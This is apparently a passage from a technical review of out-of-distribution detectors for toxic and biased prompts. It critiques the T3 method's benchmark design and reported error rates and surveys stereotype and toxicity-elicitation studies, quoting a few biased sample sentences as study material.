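- *Recall* is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the test prompt's own ball.
- *Coverage* is 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside the test prompt's own ball, and 0 otherwise.

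Precision and recall mean something different here than in classification. The names come from research on image generators, where precision describes how realistic the images are and recall describes how varied they are.

Suppose embeddings have one dimension and k is 1. Four reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so every reference ball has a radius of 1. A test batch contains three polite requests at 0.5, 1.4 and 2.6, and two insults at 6.0 and 6.2.

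| Test prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request at 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Insult at 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insult at 6.0, without the other insult in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

With both insults in the batch, the one at 6.0 correctly gets zero on every feature. Without the other insult, its nearest neighbour in the batch is the request at 2.6, so its ball grows to include the reference prompt at 3. Two of the four features then no longer mark the insult as unusual.

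T3 computes four features with each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. To learn which values are normal, it splits the reference set in half and computes the features of one half against the other. It then fits a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture to those values and scores each new prompt by how poorly its values fit that model. The reference set has about 40,000 prompts. According to the paper's main text, they come from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are collections of instructions and conversations for training assistants.

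### Results on toxic text

The table shows results on RealToxicityPrompts and three other datasets. OffensEval and Davidson contain tweets that people labelled for offensive language or hate speech, and CivilComments contains online comments. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the published FPR@95.

| System | RealToxicityPrompts | OffensEval | Davidson | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63, 96% | 0.73, 97% | 0.63, 98% | 0.62, 98% |
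| Nearest neighbour | 0.80, 83% | 0.80, 90% | 0.77, 94% | 0.80, 88% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.76, 78% | 0.82, 70% | 0.84, 66% | 0.74, 82% |
| DuoGuard | 0.79, 91% | 0.83, 75% | 0.89, 62% | 0.88, 67% |
| PolyGuard | 0.74, 54% | 0.78, 53% | 0.88, 22% | 0.79, 54% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.76, 97% | 0.81, 97% | 0.89, 91% | 0.89, 86% |
| Perspective API | 0.94, 51% | 0.92, 52% | 0.98, 11% | 0.97, 14% |
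| T3 with one-class SVM | 0.97, 17% | 0.99, 2% | 0.99, 3.5% | 0.97, 17% |

T3 performs far better than the two standard OOD scores and the guard models. Its lead over Perspective is much smaller, and Perspective does slightly better on CivilComments.

Ganguly and colleagues describe T3's 2.0% on OffensEval as a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline, which they take to be DuoGuard, at 75.2%. Perspective did better than DuoGuard, at 51.7%, so the reduction over the best baseline is 26-fold. On Davidson, they compare T3's 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, but Perspective had 10.7%, which makes the reduction about threefold.

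The guard models are also weaker baselines than they appear, because most were built to detect something other than rudeness. The conference poster by Ganguly and colleagues lists violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons and self-harm as examples of what guards such as Llama Guard look for. A guard with those categories may correctly let a rude tweet through. Perspective was designed to detect rudeness, so a comparison with it better tests whether learning from safe text alone can match learning from labelled toxic text.

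A guard's results also depend on how its outputs are converted into scores. Llama Guard normally outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and Ganguly and colleagues gave each output a fixed value, which leaves only a few possible thresholds. If none of them meets the 95% target, the detector has to treat every prompt alike, and the published rate is 100%. The table therefore also shows a second version, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. PolyGuard takes a prompt together with a response, so Ganguly and colleagues supplied the same polite refusal for every prompt, which may have affected its results.

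### What the published FPR@95 figures count

The paper describes harmful prompts as the positive class, which would make FPR@95 the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged as harmful. However, its published numbers fit the opposite convention, in which FPR@95 is the share of harmful prompts that pass as safe.

The evidence comes from OR-Bench, for which the paper gives exact sample sizes of 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts. Any share of the safe prompts must be a multiple of 1/1,500. T3's two rates, 22.17% and 25.17%, are not, but after rounding they match 133/600 and 151/600. In the same comparison, 17 of the 18 systems have rates that are multiples of 1/600.

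The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in their usual senses, also suggest that the safe prompts are the positive class. A system that labels every prompt positive gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of prompts that are positive. This gives 0.8333 if the safe prompts are the positive class and 0.444 if the toxic prompts are. Five of the weakest detectors have an F1 of exactly 0.8333.

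The toxicity tests probably used the same calculation, although the paper does not give the sample sizes needed to check. If so, the 17% on RealToxicityPrompts means T3 misses 17% of those prompts when it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Perspective catches 49%, the nearest-neighbour distance 17% and the Mahalanobis distance 4%. This reading does not change the ranking of the systems, but the figures no longer measure how many harmless users a filter would turn away.

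Under this reading, Perspective does surprisingly poorly on RealToxicityPrompts. The safe prompts are the same for all four datasets, so its threshold should be the same too, yet it detects 89% of the Davidson tweets and only 49% of the texts from RealToxicityPrompts, whose toxicity labels originally came from Perspective itself. Jigsaw later retrained Perspective, which lowered many of those scores and may explain some of the gap. The sample may also have included prompts labelled non-toxic. Ganguly and colleagues took up to 10,000 texts from each benchmark and do not mention selecting the toxic ones from this dataset. If they did not select them, T3's score of 0.97 mostly measures how well it distinguishes web sentences from instructions.

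### Safe prompts from different sources

Even if every prompt in the sample was toxic, the test has the same weakness as the comparison with story ideas, because the toxic and safe texts are different kinds of writing. The toxic texts are tweets, online comments and half-sentences from web pages, while the safe texts are instructions and conversations written for AI assistants. Ganguly and colleagues took the safe texts from the held-out part of their own collection, although CivilComments, OffensEval and Davidson all contain harmless texts of the same kind as the toxic ones.

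Another of their experiments used mathematics problems as the reference set and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as the out-of-distribution set. Nearly all the detectors performed extremely well, including ones that did badly on toxic text, which shows that a high score has little to do with harm.

Their multilingual test also needs a control. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, which they take as evidence that harmful content looks similar in all of them. But they describe the reference text as English and tested no harmless prompts from the same multilingual benchmarks, so a detector could do well on the Japanese prompts by flagging anything in Japanese. This is a realistic worry because one of the detectors Feng and colleagues tested often flagged harmless conversations in Swahili.

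Different reference sets also help explain why the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances scored about 0.99 on RealToxicityPrompts for Shen and colleagues, but only 0.80 and 0.63 here. Shen and colleagues used story ideas from one forum, which are fairly uniform, so a web sentence stands out. The assistant instructions used here range from one-line questions to long passages and code, so many safe prompts are also far from the average and a web sentence looks less unusual.

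An example in the T3 paper shows the same effect. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe prompts, all from Alpaca, with 2,000 toxic texts from several benchmarks, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94. With the mixed reference set, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73 on the four datasets in the table.

A Gaussian mixture with eight clusters had an AUROC of 0.63 on RealToxicityPrompts, the same as the Mahalanobis distance, which treats several collections as a single cluster. Using a single cluster is therefore probably not the reason the Mahalanobis distance did poorly.

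The embeddings also came from different types of model. Shen and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which generates text, while the T3 tests of standard detectors used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Such a model may discard some of the information about format and style that made the datasets easy to separate. Its smaller size is not the main reason for the difference in results, because a nearest-neighbour detector called CIDER still had an AUROC of only 0.78 with a 4-billion-parameter embedding model. Since both the reference set and the type of model changed, we can't say how much each contributed.

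### The same tweets with a matched reference set

No independent team appears to have replicated T3's toxicity results. The closest outside evidence is *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors on the datasets behind OffensEval and Davidson. It took both the normal and the offensive tweets from the same dataset and limited offensive tweets to about 3% of each sample.

One study combined eight embedding models with eight detectors, including the nearest-neighbour distance and the one-class SVM. The highest AUROC from any combination was 0.56 on the OffensEval tweets and 0.64 on the Davidson tweets. The OffensEval sample contained only 21 offensive tweets, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.69. The Davidson sample contained 124, so its range is narrower, at about 0.59 to 0.69.

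The same detectors worked well on other kinds of text. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.96 on spam emails, which often contain garbled words and links. Cao and colleagues found that spam formed compact clusters in embedding space, while offensive tweets were scattered among the normal ones. One offensive tweet, which called the supporters of a movement racist, lay in the middle of the normal tweets.

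Cao and colleagues did not test T3, so their results are not a failed replication of it, but they do allow a comparison of nearest-neighbour distance under two set-ups. On OffensEval tweets, it had an AUROC of 0.80 when the safe texts were assistant instructions, and no better than 0.56 when they were other tweets. The embedding models also differed, and Cao and colleagues fitted the detectors to samples that included the few offensive tweets. But the most obvious explanation for the drop is that, when all the texts were tweets, the detector could no longer score well by separating tweets from instructions.

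A more complex detector may not help much. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared detectors across news, social media and scientific texts. Deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones, such as nearest-neighbour distance and the one-class SVM, when using embeddings from large language models, and the quality of the embeddings mattered much more.

### Harmful questions that look typical

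T3 does much worse when harmful prompts have the same form as ordinary requests. BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety, and XSTest combines harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. A harmful question such as "How can I steal from a shop without getting caught?" has the same grammar and length as a question about baking bread. Ganguly and colleagues again compared the prompts with their held-out safe instructions:

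| System | BeaverTails AUROC | XSTest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| T3 with one-class SVM | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| T3 with Gaussian mixture | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Perspective API | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DuoGuard | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Perspective and DuoGuard, which were trained on labelled examples, did better than T3 on both. T3's one-class SVM version was better than its Gaussian mixture version on all the toxicity benchmarks but worse here, so a developer with no harmful examples would not know which to choose.

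The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.25, which is worse than chance. In about three out of four pairs, it scored the harmful question as more typical than the safe prompt. The safe instructions probably vary more than the harmful questions. They include code, long passages and odd tasks, while most of the harmful questions are short and grammatical, and so lie close to the average instruction.

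Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.25 to 0.75 on BeaverTails but lower it from 0.63 to 0.37 on RealToxicityPrompts. Both tests use the same reference set, so it can't be used to decide whether to reverse the score.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a simpler score, the similarity of a text's embedding to the average of known safe texts. Suppose safe texts average 0.8 along some direction. If harmful texts average 0.7, the safe texts look more typical, but if harmful texts average 0.9, the harmful texts do. The safe texts are identical in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from them alone which case applies.

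Kadadekar also tested the score on real data. One test used only BeaverTails questions with both safe and unsafe answers, so that a difference in topic could not separate the two groups. A second test used pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, another human-labelled collection.

| Score | BeaverTails AUROC | PKU-SafeRLHF AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average safe answer | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
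| Length of the answer | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Position between the average safe and unsafe answers | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.74 |

The ranges cover four embedding models. An answer's length was about as informative as its similarity to safe answers on BeaverTails, and clearly more informative on PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding the average unsafe answer to the comparison improved every result, so the embeddings did contain information about safety. These tests scored answers instead of prompts. Kadadekar does not extend the claim to methods that also model how safe texts vary, such as the Mahalanobis distance, but the 0.25 on BeaverTails shows that these methods can also rank unsafe texts as safer than safe ones.

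Detectors did worst on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired assistant responses with a human judgement of which is better. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred responses as the reference set and treated the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried, including guard models, had an AUROC of about 0.5.

They attribute this to the data. The preferred responses contain a lot of toxic material, such as lists of profanities, and the embeddings of the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. The labels are also poorly suited to this test, since a rejected response is only the one a person liked less. The result is weak evidence of how well T3 finds toxic prompts, but it confirms that a detector cannot find toxic text when its reference set contains a lot of it.

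T3 performed much better on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts sound risky enough that assistants sometimes refuse them. Ganguly and colleagues replaced the general instructions with 3,500 of these borderline safe prompts, then tested how well T3 separated other borderline safe prompts from the benchmark's toxic ones. T3's AUROC was 0.91 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.93 with the one-class SVM.

This is the closest the paper comes to a fair test of the idea, because the reference, safe and toxic prompts all come from one project. Changing the reference set seems to have mattered a great deal, since the ordinary Gaussian mixture scored 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.75 here with the same settings. But the toxic prompts also differ between the two tests, and the paper does not report whether the ones here match the safe prompts in length or wording.

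T3 matched DuoGuard, a guard trained on harmful examples, on OR-Bench, where both had an AUROC of 0.93. Ganguly and colleagues tried to improve T3 by having a language model add a safety analysis to each prompt, but this lowered its AUROC to 0.86. They think the analyses made borderline safe prompts look more like harmful ones.

### When toxic prompts are rare in a batch

The OR-Bench result still depends on the experiment's second unusual feature. T3 computes recall and coverage from the distances between test prompts, so the same prompt can get a different score in a different batch. In the one-dimensional example, the insult at 6.0 had a coverage of 0 when another insult was nearby and 1 when there wasn't one.

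In the *Forte* paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that these two features make the method a two-sample test, which compares one group of inputs with another. They don't consider this a problem because people usually test a mixture of normal and unusual inputs anyway. This is true of benchmarks. In OR-Bench, 29% of the test prompts were toxic, and the toxicity tests used up to 10,000 texts per benchmark. But toxic content makes up only 0.1% to 3% of online content, according to an estimate that Gehman and colleagues cite.

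If a batch contains one toxic prompt and the rest come from the same source as the reference set, the toxic prompt's distances to the other batch prompts and to the reference prompts follow the same distribution, however far away it is. In a batch of n prompts, the chance that a given reference prompt falls inside its ball is k/n, the same as for a safe prompt. Recall and coverage alone therefore cannot distinguish a lone toxic prompt from a safe one.

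The intermediate cases follow from a short calculation. Let π be the toxic share of the batch, and suppose that toxic prompts fall near a particular toxic prompt ρ times as often as safe prompts do. If the batch and the reference set are the same size, the batch is

b = (1 − π) + π · ρ

times as dense as the reference set around that prompt. Coverage is 0 only if the k nearest prompts, from the batch and the reference set combined, all belong to the batch. So

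P(coverage = 1) = 1 − ( b / (1 + b) )^k.

With k = 5 and ρ = 100, both invented for illustration, the results are:

| Prompt and batch | Chance that coverage is 1 |
|---|---|
| Toxic prompt, 40% of batch toxic | 11% |
| Toxic prompt, 1% of batch toxic | 87% |
| Toxic prompt, 0.1% of batch toxic | 96% |
| Safe prompt, none of batch toxic | 97% |

Coverage separates toxic from safe prompts very well when 40% of the batch is toxic, but it loses most of that advantage at 1% and almost all of it at 0.1%. Toxic prompts that cluster more tightly would remain detectable at lower rates. However, Cao and colleagues found that offensive tweets were scattered, which suggests that real toxic prompts may cluster less.

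Other research suggests the same limitation. In *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry say that typicality tests work on groups of unusual inputs but not on individual ones. Kadadekar replaced the average unsafe answer with the average of an unlabelled mixture of answers. This recovered part or most of the improvement, but much less when only 5% of the mixture was unsafe.

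Ganguly and colleagues did not report how T3 performs when toxic prompts are rare, but they tested a version that uses only precision and density, which depend on the reference set and not on the batch. Across four benchmarks, this version had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.97 and a published FPR@95 between 21% and 35%, while the version with all four features had an FPR@95 of at most 1.6%. The reduced version still did much better than nearest-neighbour distance did in the main tests, perhaps because it combines three encoders and adjusts for the density of reference prompts in each region.

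Even the FPR@95 of 21% to 35% for the version with two features may be optimistic. In the same comparison, the full T3 had an FPR@95 of at most 1.6% on all four benchmarks, including RealToxicityPrompts, but in the main results it had 17% on that dataset. The paper does not explain the gap. If the smaller comparison was easier, the version with two features would probably do worse under the conditions of the main test.

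A safe prompt's expected recall also depends on the batch size, n. It equals k/n, so with k = 5 it is 0.05 in a batch of 100 and 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000. A one-class model trained on values from large batches could therefore treat every prompt in a small batch as abnormal. A prompt that arrives alone has no neighbours in its batch, so its recall and coverage are undefined.

A developer could solve both problems by adding the same set of toxic prompts to every batch, but T3 was designed to work without examples of harm.

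### Larger encoders and the choice of reference set

Larger embedding models made T3 perform worse in tests by Ganguly and colleagues, although their conference poster describes T3 as future-proof because it can use better embedding models as they appear. The table gives the AUROC and published FPR@95 for the one-class SVM version.

| Dataset | Original three encoders | 4B embedding model | 8B embedding model |
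|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.97, 17% | 0.88, 41% | 0.90, 38% |
| OffensEval | 0.99, 2% | 0.89, 41% | 0.90, 40% |
| Davidson | 0.99, 3.5% | 0.93, 23% | 0.94, 18% |
| CivilComments | 0.97, 17% | 0.88, 40% | 0.92, 35% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, T3's AUROC was below Perspective's on all four datasets. Most of the standard OOD detectors improved with the larger models. The ordinary Gaussian mixture, for example, rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on RealToxicityPrompts.

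Ganguly and colleagues ran this experiment to check whether a small embedding model had put the other detectors at a disadvantage. T3 still beats those detectors, so they conclude that its advantage comes from its method. They do not discuss why T3 got worse.

The larger models may have replaced all three original encoders, leaving T3 with four features instead of 12. In the *Forte* paper, Ganguly and colleagues used some kinds of vehicle as the reference set and tested images of similar vehicles. Adding a second image encoder reduced the FPR@95 from 61% to 27%. If having fewer encoders explains the drop here, the variety of T3's encoders matters more than their individual quality. Until someone tests this, the 2% on OffensEval is a result for one particular set of three encoders.

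Ganguly and colleagues say the reference set must be curated, because T3 works when that set really represents safe use and fails when it contains the harmful patterns T3 should detect. They add that guard models also need good data, since they fail on text unlike their training data.

This is a reasonable explanation for HH-RLHF, but not for BeaverTails or XSTest. According to the paper's appendix, those tests used the same mixture of safe prompts as the toxicity benchmarks. With that reference set, AUROC was 0.99 on offensive tweets but 0.61 on the harmful questions in BeaverTails. Detection fails there because harmful and harmless questions are similar, and removing toxic text from the reference set would not change that.

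The appendix also contradicts the main text about what the mixture contains. It lists four sources in equal parts, including HH-RLHF, whose preferred responses Ganguly and colleagues describe as full of toxic content. If the appendix is right, T3 separated offensive tweets almost perfectly even though a quarter of its reference set came from HH-RLHF. That result is much easier to explain if T3 was responding to the difference between a tweet and a message to an assistant than if it was responding mainly to toxicity.

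## Biased prompts without toxic words, and harmless prompts that draw out toxic text

"Old people are bad with computers" is a biased prompt that states a stereotype without toxic words. "Two Muslims walked into a" is an eliciting prompt that is harmless in itself, but GPT-3 usually continued it with violence. Unlike an insult, neither prompt contains offensive words that a detector could respond to.

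### Stereotypes that models find likely

To test whether language models learn stereotypes, researchers have compared the probabilities that models give to nearly identical sentences. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains 16,995 test items about gender, profession, race and religion, written by American crowdworkers. Half are sentences with a blank, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three ways to fill it: a stereotype ("soft"), its opposite ("determined") and an unrelated word ("fish"). The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which a model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than the opposite one. A score of 50 means no overall preference. On the fill-in items, the three sizes of GPT-2 scored 60.4, 62.9 and 63.9, and the largest model scored highest.

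In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) used 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe. In one pair, the first sentence says that nobody would expect an important discovery from a female astrophysicist, and the second says the same of a male one. They tested three models that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. BERT scored the more stereotyped sentence as more likely in 60.5% of pairs, RoBERTa in 64.1% and ALBERT in 67.0%.

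These are old models, and both datasets have flaws. Preferring the "stereotype" is sometimes reasonable, as in StereoSet's item about whether a chef makes delicious or disgusting food. *RobustDebias*, a 2026 paper on reducing bias, acknowledges noise in CrowS-Pairs but uses it because it is widely used. The results are still directly relevant to likelihood-based detection, because Nadeem and colleagues ranked sentences by GPT-2's average log-probability per token, which is the reverse of ranking them by perplexity. On the fill-in items, a detector using GPT-2's perplexity would have rated the stereotype as the more unusual version only 36% to 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

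Training the model on safe text first would help only if that text contained fewer stereotypes, and removing toxic text does not ensure this. A likelihood ratio would not help much either. If the background model and the reference model have both learned the stereotype that old people struggle with computers, it cancels out in the ratio.

Sentiment is also a weak clue to bias. Nadeem and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over StereoSet, and it rated 59% of the stereotypes and 67% of the anti-stereotypes as positive or neutral.

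### One pair worked through

The log-likelihood of a sentence from CrowS-Pairs has two parts. Let M be the words that name the group and U the rest of the sentence:

log p(S) = log p(M) + log p(U | M).

A sentence's log-probability can be split into two parts. The first depends on how common the group's name is, and the second on how well the rest of the sentence fits that group. Nangia and colleagues compared only an approximation of the second part, because a name like "John" could otherwise look more likely than "Shaniqua" just by being more common. An ordinary perplexity detector adds the two parts together.

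The table uses invented numbers for sentences of six tokens. It gives surprisal in bits, so higher numbers mean less likely text.

| Sentence | Group word | Rest | Total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people are bad with computers | 10 | 17 | 27 | 23 |
| Young people are bad with computers | 9 | 21 | 30 | 32 |
| Elderly people are bad with computers | 14 | 17 | 31 | 36 |
| Elderly people are good with computers | 14 | 20 | 34 | 51 |

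The stereotype about old people has the lowest perplexity of the four, so a detector would rate it the most normal. Its counterpart about young people has a higher perplexity, even though "young" is the more common opening word here, because the rest of the sentence fits young people less well.

Replacing "old" with "elderly" makes the stereotype score as more unusual than the sentence about young people, but only because "elderly" is a rarer way to start a sentence. With a threshold of 34, the detector would pass the sentence about old people and flag both sentences about elderly people, including the one that contradicts the stereotype, which has the highest score. A perplexity filter could therefore be slightly more likely to block people who write against a stereotype than people who repeat it.

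Embedding distance has a different problem because it gives similar scores to sentences with similar embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of the first two sentences have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. The distance between them is then √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. By the triangle inequality, their distances to any reference prompt differ by at most 0.2, and so do their nearest-neighbour scores. The actual difference will usually be smaller, and either sentence could get the higher score, since nothing in the reference set marks one as the stereotype.

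The Mahalanobis distance could magnify the gap between two sentences that differ only in the words "old" and "young" if safe prompts vary little in the direction that separates those words. But the detector would then be responding to the group word. Whether a sentence repeats a stereotype depends on what people in a society commonly believe about the group, which the form of the sentence does not show.

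### Flagging a group's name

The invented figures for "old" and "elderly" illustrate a difference that researchers have measured in real models. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, built HolisticBias, a dataset of about 460,000 sentences made by putting nearly 600 descriptions of people into 26 templates such as "I love [group]" and "Hi, I'm [person]". Most of the sentences express no stereotype.

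They then compared the perplexities of the sentences within each category, such as nationality or ability. Their measure is the share of pairs of descriptions for which one reliably gets a higher perplexity than the other. For GPT-2 and the template "I love [group]", the results included:

| Category | Pairs that differ | Most likely descriptions | Least likely descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | 78% | in the military, with no children | asylum-seeking, US-born |
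| Social and economic class | 77% | working-class, middle-class | low-income, upper-class |
| Ability | 75% | able-bodied, who is deaf | wheelchair-user, non-disabled |
| Nationality | 38% | Filipino, Indian | Dominican, Korean |

The descriptions listed within a category have the same number of tokens, so length does not explain their order. The least likely descriptions include some for groups that are not disadvantaged, such as "non-disabled", "US-born" and "upper-class", probably because people rarely mention such things about themselves or others.

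Smith and colleagues also included meaningless invented words as a baseline for deliberately out-of-distribution text. These had much higher perplexities than real descriptions, so most group names are far from that extreme. But a detector with a strict threshold could still flag "I love wheelchair users" while passing "I love people in the military", though neither sentence is biased.

Templates that express a strong opinion, whether "love" or "hate", also produced sentences with higher perplexities on average than neutral templates did, and with larger differences between groups. A detector could therefore give high scores to affectionate sentences about a rarely mentioned group.

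Trained classifiers make similar mistakes. Smith and colleagues found that a classifier for offensive dialogue tended to rate statements such as "I'm gay" as offensive. Shen and colleagues used low-scoring HolisticBias sentences as safe text when updating their model. The developer of an OOD detector can use the remedy that worked for Swahili and add harmless sentences about many groups to the reference set. This should reduce false alarms about group names, but it would probably also make stereotypes about those groups look more normal, because the stereotypes name the same groups in similar sentences.

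### No tests on stereotype datasets

Apparently no one has published a test of an OOD detector on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs or a similar dataset. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on benchmarks for toxicity, hate speech, attacks on safety training and several other harms, but not on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. The benchmark by Feng and colleagues covers seven kinds of failure, including flattery, deception and insecure code, but not stereotyping. Shen and colleagues applied OOD detectors to "high-bias" prompts, but those prompts had been selected using toxicity classifiers.

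The published evidence that "biased" prompts are out of distribution therefore applies to toxic prompts. The likelihood results suggest that stereotypes in polite language are in distribution.

A direct test would take little compute. It would score both sentences in each CrowS-Pairs pair and count how often the stereotype gets the higher OOD score. The two sentences share a source, format and length, so the differences that complicated the toxicity tests would not affect the result. With 1,508 pairs, the test could reliably detect a preference as small as 54% to 46%. Results would need to be broken down by group, since a detector could score above 50% just because disadvantaged groups have rarer names.

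### Harmless prompts and toxic continuations

Prompts that elicit toxic text would be harder for a detector to find, because they may express nothing objectionable themselves. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48% of the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues measured similar rates for other models, including 60% for GPT-1 and 50% for GPT-3. The rate for a model called CTRL was 50% when it was set to write like web pages and 44% when it was set to write like Wikipedia.

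Counting whether any of 25 attempts produces toxic text gives a higher rate than someone who asks once would face. If every prompt carried the same risk and the attempts were independent, GPT-2's 48% would correspond to 2.6% per attempt. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same small version of GPT-2 and found that about 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic.

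The higher figure makes sense if some prompts are much more likely than others to produce toxic text. A prompt that produces ten toxic continuations in 25 attempts counts only once in the first measure but raises the second a lot. Changes to Perspective API between the two studies could also have affected the comparison, though the changes other researchers recorded mostly lowered its scores.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts, about 1.2% of the dataset, that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation from each of the five original models. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, and others were innocuous openings like the "full of" example.

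Later training reduces the rate considerably. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave toxic and non-toxic prompts to several open models from 2022 to 2024. They report that, after non-toxic prompts, the toxicity rate was 20.3% for the pretrained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 2.6% for the version trained to follow instructions. The paper describes this rate loosely, so it is safer to compare the models with one another than with GPT-2. After toxic prompts, the rates were 98.8% and 62.8%, so instruction training cut the rate by a much larger proportion when the prompt was harmless.

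### Neutral prompts that name a group

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Of the completions, 66 contained words or phrases from a list of violent terms. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", the rate was about 15%. The completions varied in weapon and setting, so the model was not just repeating a few memorised headlines.

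Both prompts resemble the opening of a joke and differ in one word. An OOD detector would probably give them similar scores, although one was more than four times as likely as the other to produce violent text.

In this experiment, prompts with unusual wording were not riskier. Extending the prompt to say that the two men walked into a mosque to worship peacefully still produced consistently violent completions. Starting the prompt with "Muslims are hard-working" reduced the violent share to about 20%. The very strange sentence "Muslims are luxurious" was also among the more effective additions. A perplexity detector might well have flagged that version and passed the original, which led to violent completions more often.

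In StereoSet, a combination of BERT and two sizes of GPT-2 preferred the stereotype in only 46.6% of the items about Muslims, which gave no sign of this result. The comparison is imperfect because the models were different, but it suggests that a model's choice between two given sentences can be a poor guide to what it writes freely.

A prompt can draw out biased text without naming the group. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the experiment with InstructGPT, a later model that OpenAI had trained to avoid such output. They found few violent completions and only a weak bias against Muslims. When they used common names associated with each religion instead of naming the religion, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with either kind of prompt.

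### Stereotyped stories from recent models

Newer models rarely write anything so blatant in response to an ordinary request, but measurements from 2026 still find stereotypes in their stories. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and the model had to invent the rest.

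They then looked for attributes that appeared together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b).

If 2% of all characters worked in finance but 8% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 4. The analysis kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in Britain rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all of them linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, which newer models have since replaced. Both get nearly perfect scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping, so such scores do not rule out stereotyped writing.

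Checking each prompt or response separately would miss these patterns. The bias is in how often the model writes a story about a Jewish banker, since one such story is not biased in itself.

Smaller differences are even harder to notice. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using prompts that differed only in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. They analysed nearly 63,000 stories with lists of words associated with agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and connection). Compared with stories for daughters, stories for sons used agency words 8.5% more often, assertive words 18.9% more often and communion words 6.7% less often.

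Stories for sons had 34.9 agency words per thousand, and stories for daughters had 32.1. A 150-word story would have about 5.2 such words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter, so the difference only shows up over many stories. The overall shift from communion towards agency went in the same direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though in one of them it was small enough to be chance. A detector that flagged "Write a bedtime story for my daughter" would be useless, because ordinary users send exactly this kind of request.

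### What a detector cannot know from the prompt

The harm in these cases depends on the model as well as the prompt. Shen and colleagues define a model's risk on a prompt x as the expected bias score of what it writes:

R(θ; x) = E[ b(y) ], with y drawn from p_θ(y | x).

Here θ stands for the deployed model's parameters, y for a continuation and b(y) for its bias score. An OOD score s(x) from a separate embedding model does not depend on θ, so it stays the same when a developer retrains the deployed model, even if the risk changes.

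Gehman and colleagues tested the original GPT-2 and two versions they had trained further, generating 25 continuations for each of the same non-toxic prompts. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the prompts. The share was 23% after further training on non-toxic documents and 77% after further training on toxic ones. A detector that reads only the prompts would have given them the same scores for all three models.

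A detector could instead use the deployed model's own activations, which do depend on θ. Muthukumarana and colleagues examined such activations in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The activations at the end of the prompt clearly encoded whether the story was for a daughter or a son, but using them did not reliably improve predictions of how the wording would differ. Swapping the activations between the two prompts had no more effect than random changes of the same size. This was a small experiment on one model, and other layers or larger models might give better predictions.

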